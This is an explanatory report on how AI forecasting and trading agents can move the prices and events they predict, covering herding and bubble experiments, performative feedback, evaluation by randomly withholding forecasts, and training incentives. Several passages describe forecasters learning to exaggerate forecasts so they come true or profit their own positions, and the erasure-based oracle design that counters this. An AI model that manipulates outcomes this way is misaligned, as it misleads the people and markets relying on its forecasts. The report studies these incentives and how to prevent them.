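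Agents can also amplify a fall in prices when nothing has misled them. *Agentic Trading (2026)* points out that similar agents may all sell at once because they reach their limits for acceptable losses together. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents copied a language model that sold when prices fell, and they deepened a crash modeled on the "Flash Crash" of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Khandani and Lo think something similar happened in 2007, but with agents it could happen within minutes.

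### When forecasts set the price

In some laboratory markets, the agents' forecasts determine the price directly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment with 15 language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and a computer calculated each price as

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

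Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 60, because a forecast of 60 gives a price of 60. The equation can be rewritten as 60 + 0.95 × (average forecast − 60). This has the same form as the linear example, with an influence of 0.95, except that a forecast of the next price moves the current one.

The agents placed no orders and earned points only for predicting the price accurately, up to 1,300 a round. If all six kept forecasting 120, twice the asset's value, the price would be about 117 and each would earn about 1,083 points. If one agent forecast the asset's value of 60 while the others stayed at 120, it would miss the price by almost 48 and earn nothing. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives each agent a reason to agree with the others, whether or not they are right about the value.

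Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three rounds. Five of the 15 models formed bubbles when all six agents used the same model. The results for those five, for people and for three of the other models were:

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 17 | 17 | 954 |
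| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 20 | 919 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 6 | 913 |
| o3 | 6 | 6 | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 6 | 428 |
| People | 6 | 5 | 790 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 |

The rules capped forecasts at 1,000, so the price could not exceed about 955. Saxena and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot extrapolate a trend well enough to start a bubble, the strongest calculate that the asset is worth 60, and those in between readily extrapolate. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

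Mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. The researchers ran 50 markets with the same six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of these markets, some after a long calm period.

The strong models did not hold the price down, because sticking to 60 would have earned them fewer points. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60 but soon began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points a round, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. In the same position, GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously and earned only 320 points a round, but the bubbles formed more slowly.

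Several of the stronger models recognized the original experiment, and Gemini sometimes mentioned the price equation, which was not in its instructions. None of the models could recall how high the human bubbles had gone. Still, a model trained on descriptions of an experiment may forecast the asset's value more confidently than it would in an unfamiliar market.

### When agents forecast and trade

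In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) studied agents that both forecast prices and place orders. Each market ran for 20 rounds and had either 20 agents using the same model or 24 agents split equally between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and its instructions gave the value of a share as exactly 14.

In every round, each agent forecast the price for that round and for two, five and ten rounds later. It also submitted orders to buy or sell, and an auction set the price at the level where the most shares would change hands. The auction did not use the forecasts and other agents could not see them, so a forecast could affect the price only through the orders of the agent that made it.

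Agents that expected a higher price were more likely to buy, and Ouyang and Sui found a closer connection between forecasts and trades than earlier research had found among human investors. The agents also extrapolated from recent price changes. After a 10% rise, they expected the price to gain roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more over the next ten rounds than they otherwise would have. Forecasts of further gains led to purchases, which raised the price and seemed to confirm the forecasts.

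Averaged over all the markets, the price rose above 14 and later fell back. Mispricing varied widely across the 14 models. The price was typically about 10.7 away from the true value with Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 away with GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.03 away with DeepSeek V3. Pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3 reduced the mispricing, but with some other pairs it was about as large as with their worse member alone.

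GPT-4o Mini appears stable in *Machine Spirits* and very unstable in *Dissecting AI Trading*, partly because the papers define a bubble differently. *Dissecting AI Trading* counts any price above 14 as a bubble, while *Machine Spirits* requires a price five times the true value. GPT-4o Mini overpriced the asset in both experiments, but never by enough to meet the stricter definition.

During bubbles, agents often wrote that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to someone else later. When Ouyang and Sui told every agent to chase trends, the average price apparently rose from about 17 to 22, and when they told every agent to focus on the share's value, it fell to about 15.4. A company that gives thousands of customers' agents the same instructions could therefore influence a price without publishing a forecast.

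The agents also had a reason to make their forecasts come true, because each forecast within 2.5 of the actual price earned 5 units of cash. If only prices within the 20 rounds counted, a perfect forecaster could earn 315 units, about twice the value of its starting cash and shares. Ouyang and Sui do not report whether any agent traded to make its forecasts come true. One of the 20 agents acting alone would have had limited power to move the price, but all 20 would have had much more if they made the same forecast.

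### Why some experiments find less herding

Experiments at the Federal Reserve seem to show the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding studies with language models. Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other people. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades, in which one trader after another copies the crowd, affected 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's.

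A small example shows how a cascade starts. Suppose each trader privately receives a tip that is right 70% of the time, and the price is fixed. The first two traders buy. The third has a tip to sell but can infer that the first two had tips to buy. With two tips to buy and one to sell, buying has a 70% chance of being right, so the third trader buys as well. The fourth trader learns nothing from this purchase, because the third would have bought whichever tip they had received.

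The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiments each had their own information. When one agent's tip is wrong, another's may be right, so a market gains if each agent trusts its own. In the misleading-commentary experiment, every agent read the same text, so an agent that ignored the other traders would still have traded as they did. Low herding in Hansen and Lee's experiments is therefore compatible with high correlation in the other experiments.

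An agent's goal also affects whether it herds. Hansen and Lee found that explicit instructions to maximize profit could lead models to herd, because copying others is sometimes the most profitable choice. Real trading agents usually have such a goal. The agents in *Machine Spirits* had an even stronger reason to agree, since the others' forecasts determined the price used to grade them.

### When everyone uses a forecast that works

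Even an accurate forecast can lose its value to traders once enough of them use it. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from news about individual companies, but that this became harder as more investors adopted language models. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, summarizes the result.

Suppose a share trades at $100 when good news appears, and a model forecasts that the price will reach $103 by tomorrow. If only one small trader has the model, that trader can buy at $100 and gain about 3%. If thousands have it, they all buy immediately and the price jumps to $103. The forecast of tomorrow's price is still correct, but the forecast of a 3% gain is wrong for anyone who buys after the jump.

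When many agents buy on the same forecast, the market benefits if the forecast is right, because the price reflects the news sooner. If the model has misread the news, their buying moves the price to the wrong level. Lopez-Lira and Tang's result fits this account, but other changes in trading over the same period could explain part of the decline they found.

### When prices conform to the traders' model

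Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, describe what happens when most traders value an asset with the same model. They study market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. If s is the price and r is the value that the prevailing model gives, the price changes over a short time dt by

ds = f(r − s)dt + σdW

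The first term pulls the price toward r, and f is the strength of the pull. The second term adds random noise, whose size depends on the volatility σ. If f is zero, the model has no effect on the price. If f is 1 and r stays at 102 while the price is 100, the expected price after one unit of time is about 101.26.

Suppose the market makers all believe, for no good reason, that the price will rise by 0.5 over the next unit of time. They offer to buy and sell around a value slightly above the current price, which pulls the price up. With f = 1, the expected rise is 0.25, half of what they predicted. With f = 2, it is 0.5, so their groundless belief appears correct. With f = 4, it is 1, so their forecast seems too low.

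A trader who understands the feedback can profit from traders who don't. If the feedback is weak, this trader sells to the others, because the price will rise by less than they think. If it is strong, the trader buys early and sells to them later.

Kleitsikas and colleagues then look for a performatively stable strategy, one that is still the best choice given the prices it produces. In this example, the only stable valuation is the current price, with no predicted rise or fall. At the final moment, the price has no time left to change, so the valuation must equal the price. Just before that, the price could rise only if the valuation later differed from it, which it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start.

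Their paper warns that traders who keep updating their model may not reach a stable state. In this simple case, the equations imply that they eventually would if they all adopted the last period's expected rise as their new prediction:

| Update | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
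| 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

When the pull is strong, the shared belief becomes more extreme before it fades. Traders who judged their model by its first few updates would conclude that they should have predicted a larger rise.

Market makers can also collectively move the price without predicting anything. Under a standard strategy, a market maker who holds too many shares lowers both the buying and selling price to sell some. If most market makers hold too many and use this strategy, the price drifts down predictably. A stable strategy exists here too, but it requires a larger adjustment. With f = 0.5 and two units of time left, the market maker has to lower the valuation by 72% more than under the standard strategy.

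In simulations of this second case, a market maker who allowed for the feedback earned more than one using the standard strategy once f exceeded about 4. The standard strategy's profits fell as f increased. However, Kleitsikas and colleagues chose the values of f rather than estimating them from a real market. They also assumed that the market maker who allowed for the feedback had no effect on the price and knew how many shares the others held, which real competitors try to hide. If many traders adopted this market maker's strategy, it would become the prevailing model and their trades would start to move the price.

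## How can such a system be evaluated?

Developers usually test a forecaster on events that have already happened. They hide the outcomes from the system, collect its forecasts and calculate an average score. This catches many faults, such as fitting old data too closely. But these forecasts cannot change past events, so the score doesn't measure any influence the system will have once people read its forecasts and it trades on them.

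*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) distinguishes historical risk from deployment risk. Historical risk is a forecaster's expected error when it only observes events, and deployment risk is its expected error when people or systems act on its forecasts. The feedback gap is deployment risk minus historical risk. Testing a forecaster on past events measures only its historical risk.

### Why more history does not help

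Schmitt proved that no amount of passive data can reveal the feedback gap, even in a very simple market where

outcome = best forecast from history + β × action + chance

The action might be the number of shares the system buys, and β is how much each share bought moves the outcome. The system took no action in the historical data, so the middle term was zero regardless of β.

Suppose a forecaster predicts share returns as well as the historical data allow, with an average squared error of 0.25 that is due entirely to chance. Once deployed, it buys one unit for each percentage point of return it predicts, and each unit bought changes the return by β percentage points. If the average square of its predictions is 1, its deployment risk (its average squared error once it is trading) is 0.25 + β². That is 0.25 if β is 0, 0.50 if β is 0.5 and 2.07 if β is −1.35. The data from before it started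 trading would be the same in all three cases, so even a century of such data could not be used to estimate β.

A live record is better because its average error estimates deployment risk directly, but only for the current number of followers and amount of money. If the system always makes the same trade on the same forecast, evaluators also cannot use the record to separate foresight from influence. When a share rises by 1% after the system buys it, the system may have foreseen the rise or caused it.

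Sometimes the gap is small enough to ignore. Schmitt proved that over a single step it is at most

L × average of (κ × size of the action)

where κ is the furthest that one unit of action can move the outcome, and L is the most that the loss can change when the outcome moves by one unit. Suppose a system typically trades 500 shares, each 100 shares move the price by at most 1 cent, and the loss is the absolute error, so L is 1. The gap is then at most 5 cents. If the forecasts typically miss by $2, a test on past events is a good guide.

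The developer has to get κ from a source other than the historical data. A small trading account does not show that the gap is small, because publishing a forecast is also an action. A free forecast with a million readers could have a large gap even if its publisher never traded.

### When the better forecaster becomes the worse one

Feedback can change which of two forecasters is more accurate. Schmitt compares a full forecaster, which predicts the whole return that a signal implies, with a cautious one, which predicts a quarter of it. If the signal implies a gain of 1% and nobody acts on the forecasts, the share gains 1% on average. The full forecaster is then right on average, and the cautious one is 0.75 percentage points too low.

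If traders act on the forecast, they buy early, which reduces the later gain. In Schmitt's example, each percentage point of forecast lowers the later return by 1.35 points at full adoption. The full forecaster's prediction of 1% therefore turns a 1% gain into a 0.35% loss, an error of 1.35 points. The cautious forecaster's prediction of 0.25% lowers the gain to 0.66%, an error of 0.41 points.

The general formula for the risk is

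(c × (1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25

where c is 1 for the full forecaster and 0.25 for the cautious one, α is the level of adoption, and the final 0.25 is the variance due to chance. This gives:

| Adoption | Risk of full forecaster | Risk of cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A leaderboard based on past events would rank the full forecaster first, but a company that chose that forecaster would have the worse one once adoption passed about 0.44.

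The cautious forecaster wins, but caution is not always better. At full adoption, the forecast that comes true is 1/2.35 of the signal, or about 43%. A forecaster that published this number would have a deployment risk of 0.25, the lowest possible. But its historical risk would be 0.58, more than twice the full forecaster's, so the usual test would penalize it for publishing the forecast that comes true.

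Schmitt chose these numbers to illustrate the theorem, and they do not describe a real market. The feedback is also very strong, since traders overshoot and turn a gain into a loss. If each point of forecast lowered the return by less than 0.6 points at full adoption, the full forecaster would stay ahead throughout.

### Withholding forecasts at random

To measure influence, an evaluator needs the system's actions to vary for reasons unrelated to the events it predicts. Schmitt proved that an ordinary regression can then estimate short-term linear feedback. Halving the error takes four times as many cases. Zillow's software updates produced this variation by accident, but a developer can produce it deliberately.

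Suppose a system records its forecasts for the outcomes of 1,000 event contracts. A computer then randomly decides, with equal odds, whether to publish or withhold each forecast. After a week, the evaluator compares the contract prices in the two groups.

If the forecasts were on average 10 points away from the market price, the results might look like this:

- **Withheld forecasts:** prices moved 3 points toward the forecasts, because other traders gradually learned what the system already knew.
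- **Published forecasts:** prices moved 5 points toward the forecasts.

Publication therefore moved prices by 2 of the 10 points, an influence of about 0.2. Without the withheld group, the evaluator could have wrongly attributed all 5 points to foresight, or all of them to influence.

The system has to record its forecasts before each coin flip. Otherwise, it could exaggerate only the forecasts that people would read. It should also follow the same trading rule in both groups, or the test will mix the effects of publishing and trading.

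*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a stronger test, in which a computer randomly predicts "yes" or "no" for each case. If the event happens more often after one prediction than after the other, the predictions must have affected it. The predictions have to be random because a good forecaster gives high forecasts to events that are likely anyway, so those events would happen more often even if the forecasts had no effect. But random predictions would mislead the readers of a public forecast, so withholding forecasts is usually more acceptable.

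### How many forecasts the test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl derived a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If s is the sum of the event's probabilities in the two groups and d is the difference between them, then

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

The 3.84 is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. With this many cases, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test misses a real effect about half the time. Roughly doubling the number raises the chance of detection to 80%. If an event has a 50% chance when the forecast is withheld, the requirements are:

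| Change caused by publication | Cases per group, from the formula | Cases per group for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 390 |
| 5 points | 770 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 39,200 |

Few forecasters answer that many questions. In a dataset that Gu and colleagues used, each AI model had forecast about 600 to 3,900 events. Splitting 3,900 events into two equal groups and comparing them would reliably detect a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in how often the events happen, but not one of 2 points.

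Detecting an effect on prices takes a much smaller sample than detecting one on events, because prices vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. If chance typically moves a contract's price by 10 points in a week, about 390 contracts per group are enough to detect a 2-point effect on the price, while detecting a 2-point effect on the event's probability takes about 9,800. Evaluators could therefore find out whether a forecast moves the market long before they know whether it changes the event.

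Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset designed to measure this kind of influence, so they tried their method on records from Zozotown, an online fashion shop. The shop had placed recommended items on the left, center or right of the page at random, and they treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks for menswear but had no detectable effect for womenswear. The menswear effect was so small that their method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

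An average effect of zero can also be misleading. If forecasts make bank failures more likely and epidemics less severe, the two effects may cancel out. The evaluator can reduce this problem by deciding in advance to analyze different kinds of events separately.

### Varying the size of orders

To test separately how the system's trades affect prices, a computer could randomly choose whether each order is half, all or twice the planned amount. That choice would be unrelated to the news, so any average difference in later prices between the three groups would be due to order size. Comparing prices a minute later and a day later would show how much of the effect lasts.

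The test needs at least three order sizes because price impact does not usually increase linearly with order size. Schmitt cites evidence that it grows roughly with the square root of order size. If an order for 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent, an order for 10,000 moves it by about 10 cents, not $1. A developer who tested only the larger order and assumed a linear relationship would expect 100 shares to move the price by 0.1 cents, a tenth of the actual move.

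An evaluator could also combine the tests by dividing the cases into four groups, in which the system publishes, trades, does both or does neither. If the system earns more per trade when it also publishes, publishing its forecasts is adding to its trading profit. Byrd's simulation made part of this comparison by running a trading agent with and without its posts. On a real exchange, the company would earn less on the orders it reduced and take more risk on the ones it doubled.

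If a real experiment would be too expensive, Schmitt suggests simulating how performance changes as more money follows the forecasts, as rivals learn to respond, or as many similar systems trade together. These simulations can reveal that a strategy is fragile, but their results depend on the developer's assumptions about price impact and behavior.

### The cost of withholding

Withholding a forecast can harm the people who would have used it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in medicine. A hospital that acts on a risk score changes its patients' outcomes, so it can't safely update the score using those outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors do not use the score to guide treatment. A larger group makes the update more accurate, but more patients miss the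 benefit of the score. They found conditions under which one size best balances these effects, and applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

A market forecaster could face the same choice with less at stake. It could withhold 10% of its forecasts instead of half. It would then need about 2.8 times as many forecasts in total for the same precision, but would withhold 44% fewer. This suits a system that answers many questions and has customers who dislike gaps.

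The evaluator may also have to wait months for the outcomes. By then, the developer may have replaced the model or readers may trust its forecasts more, so the result would not describe the current system.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) offers a different approach for cases like a navigation app. It calculates an upper limit on a model's error from the number of drivers in a sample and the share who changed their route because of the predictions. This doesn't require withholding predictions, but someone still has to find out which route each driver would have taken without the app, most reliably through a randomized experiment.

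### When the two groups affect each other

A test that randomly selects which forecasts to publish can mismeasure the effect of publication if the published forecasts also affect the cases where the system published nothing. Suppose a system publishes an optimistic forecast for one carmaker and withholds a similar forecast for its rival. Investors might sell the rival's shares to buy the first company's. If publication raises the first company's share price by $1 and lowers the rival's by 50 cents, the difference between the two changes is $1.50, which overstates the $1 effect on the first company's shares.

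Investors might instead conclude that the whole industry is doing well. If the first share rises by $1 and the second by 60 cents, the difference is only 40 cents, and the test understates the effect. Both kinds of spillover are likely in financial markets, where the same people trade many related assets.

The usual way to reduce spillovers is to assign related cases as a group. For example, a computer could publish or withhold all the forecasts for carmakers, with a separate assignment for airlines. This leaves far fewer independent cases. If prices within an industry move together, a hundred forecasts in each of 20 industries may provide little more information than 20 forecasts.

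Publishing each forecast to a random half of readers would not solve the problem either, because both halves trade at the same price. The test would show how the forecast changes readers' orders, but not how the market responds when everyone sees it. Testing the navigation app on one driver has the same limitation, because the road jams only when many drivers follow the app's advice.

### Measuring performative power

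Regulators may want one number that describes how far a company can shift people's behavior. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

the largest average change in behavior that any of the company's available actions would cause

To calculate the forecaster's power over prices exactly, an investigator would have to consider every change the company could make to its algorithm. But testing any one change gives a lower limit. In the example with 1,000 event contracts, publishing a forecast moved the price by 2 points on average, so this power is at least 2 points.

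A company with low power gains little from steering people. Hardt and colleagues proved that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a loss within 4LP of the lowest possible, where P is the company's power and L is again the most the loss can change when behavior changes by one unit. If P is 0.02 and L is 1, steering could reduce the loss by at most 0.08.

If the loss includes trading profit and the system holds 1,000 shares, a $1 change in the price is worth $1,000, so L is much larger. An investigator would therefore need to know the system's positions as well as its power.

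Competition can reduce power. In one model by Hardt and colleagues, two companies that offer equivalent services have no power, because people can switch from one to the other. If the two collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. Forecasters that rely on the same AI model might gain similar power without colluding, since readers who switched between them would see much the same forecasts.

The best measurement of performative power so far comes from web search. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how much the arrangement of search results affects what people click. The experiment used a browser extension that rearranged results at random before users saw them, so it did not need Google's cooperation.

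The experiment ran for five months with 85 participants and recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the box, advertisements and a one-place demotion together reduced clicks by 66%, but these searches were only about 3% of the total.

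The participants may not be typical users because the researchers recruited them personally, although the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a two-place demotion. The method also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what the user does in the next, and the researchers kept the changes small to make this plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, which featured in the Commission's case, had ended after a week because it worsened users' results too much.

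Clicks respond to search rankings faster and more directly than prices respond to forecasts, so the study is useful here mainly for its method. It shows that outsiders can measure a company's influence without seeing its algorithm. An outside investigator could similarly change which forecasts volunteers see on a forecasting website, but this would measure the volunteers' response, not the effect on the market.

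### Accuracy and profit are different tests

A trading record might seem a good substitute for these experiments. But an inaccurate forecaster can profit, as the earlier example from Gu and colleagues showed, and a forecaster that is more accurate than the market can lose money. Another of their examples has three possible outcomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
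| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast is bad, but its squared error is slightly lower than the market's. If the forecaster uses the Kelly criterion, a popular formula for sizing bets, it divides each dollar according to its forecast, spending 64 cents on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C. The contracts pay back only 72 cents on average. A forecaster with the same forecast makes a profit if it instead buys B and bets against A and C in proportion to its disagreement with the market.

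Gu and colleagues also simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. For four of the tested versions, the accuracy and disagreement terms of their profit formula, as a percentage of the money spent, were:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
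| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | 7.3 |

The most profitable system does not necessarily make the most accurate forecasts. Both versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market but had positive returns, although chance could explain the smaller return. Claude Fable 5 gained slightly more from accuracy than Gemini, but earned less overall because its forecasts differed less from the market's.

These simulated bets had no effect on prices, so they are another test on past events. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research division, also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It ended with $360.67, a return of 80%, but without its three best and three worst trades the return was 24%. This shows that the method can make money at real prices, after fees, at a very small scale. An account that small has almost no influence, so the trial is weak evidence of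 what would happen with millions of dollars.

### Forecasts that come true only if published

Accuracy and profit don't show whether a forecaster makes its own forecasts come true, because its influence improves both. Suppose two analysts each buy a share at $100 and forecast that it will reach $110. Both shares rise to $109. Each analyst missed by $1 and made $9, so their records are identical. But the first found a company that was worth more than its price, while the second chose an ordinary company and had enough followers to push up the price. The second analyst's influence hid most of the error in the forecast, and the same happens with any influential forecaster that holds a position.

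Similarly, in the search experiment, whichever result the researchers put at the top received the most clicks on average. If a search engine's rankings were evaluated only by clicks, almost any of these orders could therefore appear to put the best result first.

Waiting for the price to fall back may expose the second analyst, but the distorted prices on Manifold lasted for weeks. A better test is to withhold some forecasts from publication at random. If neither analyst had published, the first share would still have risen to about $109, but the second would have stayed near $100, and the second analyst's error would have grown from $1 to $10. If a forecaster's average error over many forecasts is much larger when they are withheld, that suggests it depends on its influence.

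Lower accuracy on withheld forecasts does not prove dishonesty, because an honest forecast can also depend on how people respond to it. Health officials who correctly allow for the public's precautions would forecast far too few cases if the warning were never issued. The evaluator can allow for this by asking for two forecasts before the coin flip, one assuming publication and one assuming none, and grading the one that applies. The officials might forecast 40,000 cases if they publish and 100,000 if they do not. The second analyst could do well in the withheld group only by forecasting $100 there, $10 below the published forecast, which would reveal that the analyst expected publication to raise the price.

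## How should such a system be trained?

Training should not reward a forecaster for changing the outcome it predicts. This depends mainly on whether the training method treats the outcome as fixed when it adjusts a forecast, or lets the forecast earn a better score by changing the outcome. Several methods handle this well for a system that only publishes forecasts. Trading makes the problem harder, partly because a trader has to learn how its own orders affect prices.

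### Credit for changing the outcome

Consider again the event whose probability becomes q = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6) after the forecaster publishes p. Training changes a model in small steps that reduce its loss. Under the quadratic rule, raising p changes the expected loss at a rate of

2(p − q) + a(1 − 2p)

The term 2(p − q) comes from the error in the forecast. It is zero when the forecast matches the probability, so a method that uses only this term arrives at the honest forecast, 60%. The term a(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's influence, a, which is 0.4 here. At 60% this term equals −0.08, so a method that uses both terms raises the forecast above 60%. The two terms cancel at 80%, the exaggerated forecast that scores best.

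If the reward also includes the profit on a position *x*, the formula gains a third term, −*xa*. Like the other term that contains *a*, it appears only if training counts the forecast's effect on the outcome. A method that holds the outcome fixed removes both terms, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate even if it owns the asset.

| Training method | Outcome used for scoring | Credit for influence |
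|---|---|---|
| Fitting to resolved questions | Settled before training | None |
| Retraining on recent outcomes | Affected by earlier forecasts, but held fixed | None |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | Affected by the forecast that earns the score | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning on profit | Affected by the forecast and the orders | Yes, and it grows with the position |

### How developers train forecasters now

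Most published methods use resolved questions. The developer collects questions about past events, gives the model only information from before each outcome, and scores its forecasts. Because the outcomes are already fixed, no forecast made in training can change them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses resolved questions, and proves that its reward is highest for a model that reports the correct probability given the available documents.

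A model trained this way may still exploit its influence later. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that the model might have learned to compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. This would do no harm on past events, but it could lead to manipulation once people read the forecasts.

Some developers have started to train on live events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day and keeps 500. At 8 p.m. a model searches the web and makes forecasts, which the system stores. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts by squared error and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

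*FutureWorld* stores its forecasts for training, and many of its questions are about things a forecast cannot change, such as the temperature in Dallas. The same procedure could reward the forecaster for influencing outcomes if a company published the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

Reinforcement learning does not create this incentive by itself. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a short proof for a model that picks one answer at random according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the answer's probability if the answer is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. For a fixed outcome, the average update is half the update from reducing the squared error directly.

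Even with live outcomes, the effect of training depends on how the method compares forecasts. GRPO, a popular method, has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model answers 60% many times and 80% once, and the company publishes the 80%. Publishing it raises the event's probability to 68%. The published answer then has an expected loss of 0.232, lower than the 0.240 from honestly publishing 60%. But the unpublished 60% answers are scored on the same outcome and have an expected loss of only 0.224, so training discourages the exaggeration.

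This protection disappears if the influence is above 0.5, because the published answer then moves the outcome closer to itself than to the other answers. It also disappears if the method compares forecasts that had different outcomes, such as yesterday's forecast with today's.

Developers can also use market prices as a training target. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) describes a method that counts a forecast as correct if it lies up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Prices have a further drawback when the system trades, because it could improve its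 grade by buying until the price approached its forecast.

Another option is to score the reasoning instead of the result. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good support. Scoring the quality of the research gives the model no direct credit for influencing the outcome. But someone has to decide what good research looks like, and a model could learn to write persuasive reasoning for an exaggerated forecast.

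### Training toward forecasts that come true

Methods that hold the outcome fixed tend to lead to fixed points. The simplest is repeated retraining, which approaches 60% in the example above.

No-regret learning reaches a similar result by comparing the forecaster with an imaginary rival who sees each published forecast and works out the resulting probability of the event, but doesn't know the outcome. Regret is how much better the rival would have scored on the same events. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the rival forecasts 68% and scores 0.0144 better per forecast on average, but the rival can't improve on a published forecast of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, average regret falls to zero exactly when the average error does.

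Training must score the rival on the outcomes that the forecaster's forecasts produced. If it scored the rival on the outcomes that the rival's forecasts would have caused, the forecaster would minimize its regret by publishing 80%.

A market of small traders can also produce nearly honest forecasts. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader earns a score for accuracy. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, a trader with a share w of the capital misreports by at most

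w × a × |p − 0.5|

With an influence of 0.4, a trader who has 1% of the capital can be off by at most 0.2 percentage points. A single large trader can still distort the public forecast, even if everyone else is accurate. A company could also create a large trader by running 100 small ones and training them all on their combined profit.

None of these methods determines which fixed point the forecaster reaches, as the bank-run example showed for retraining. *Performative Learning Theory* proves a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from the resulting data.

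Trading can slow the correction of errors. Suppose publishing the forecast has an influence of 0.5 on a share price, and the system's orders add another 0.4 because it buys whenever its forecast is high. With publication alone, five rounds of retraining reduce a $20 error to about 60 cents. With trading as well, almost $12 remains. If the orders added 0.5 instead, retraining would never correct the error.

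### Forecasting a world where nobody reads the forecast

A developer can avoid rewarding a system for its influence by rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Occasionally, in a step called an erasure, a computer hides the oracle's answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

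The reward is I × S(p, y), where I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S scores the forecast p against the outcome y. An erased answer cannot affect y, so the oracle does best by honestly forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from the effects of answers that people read.

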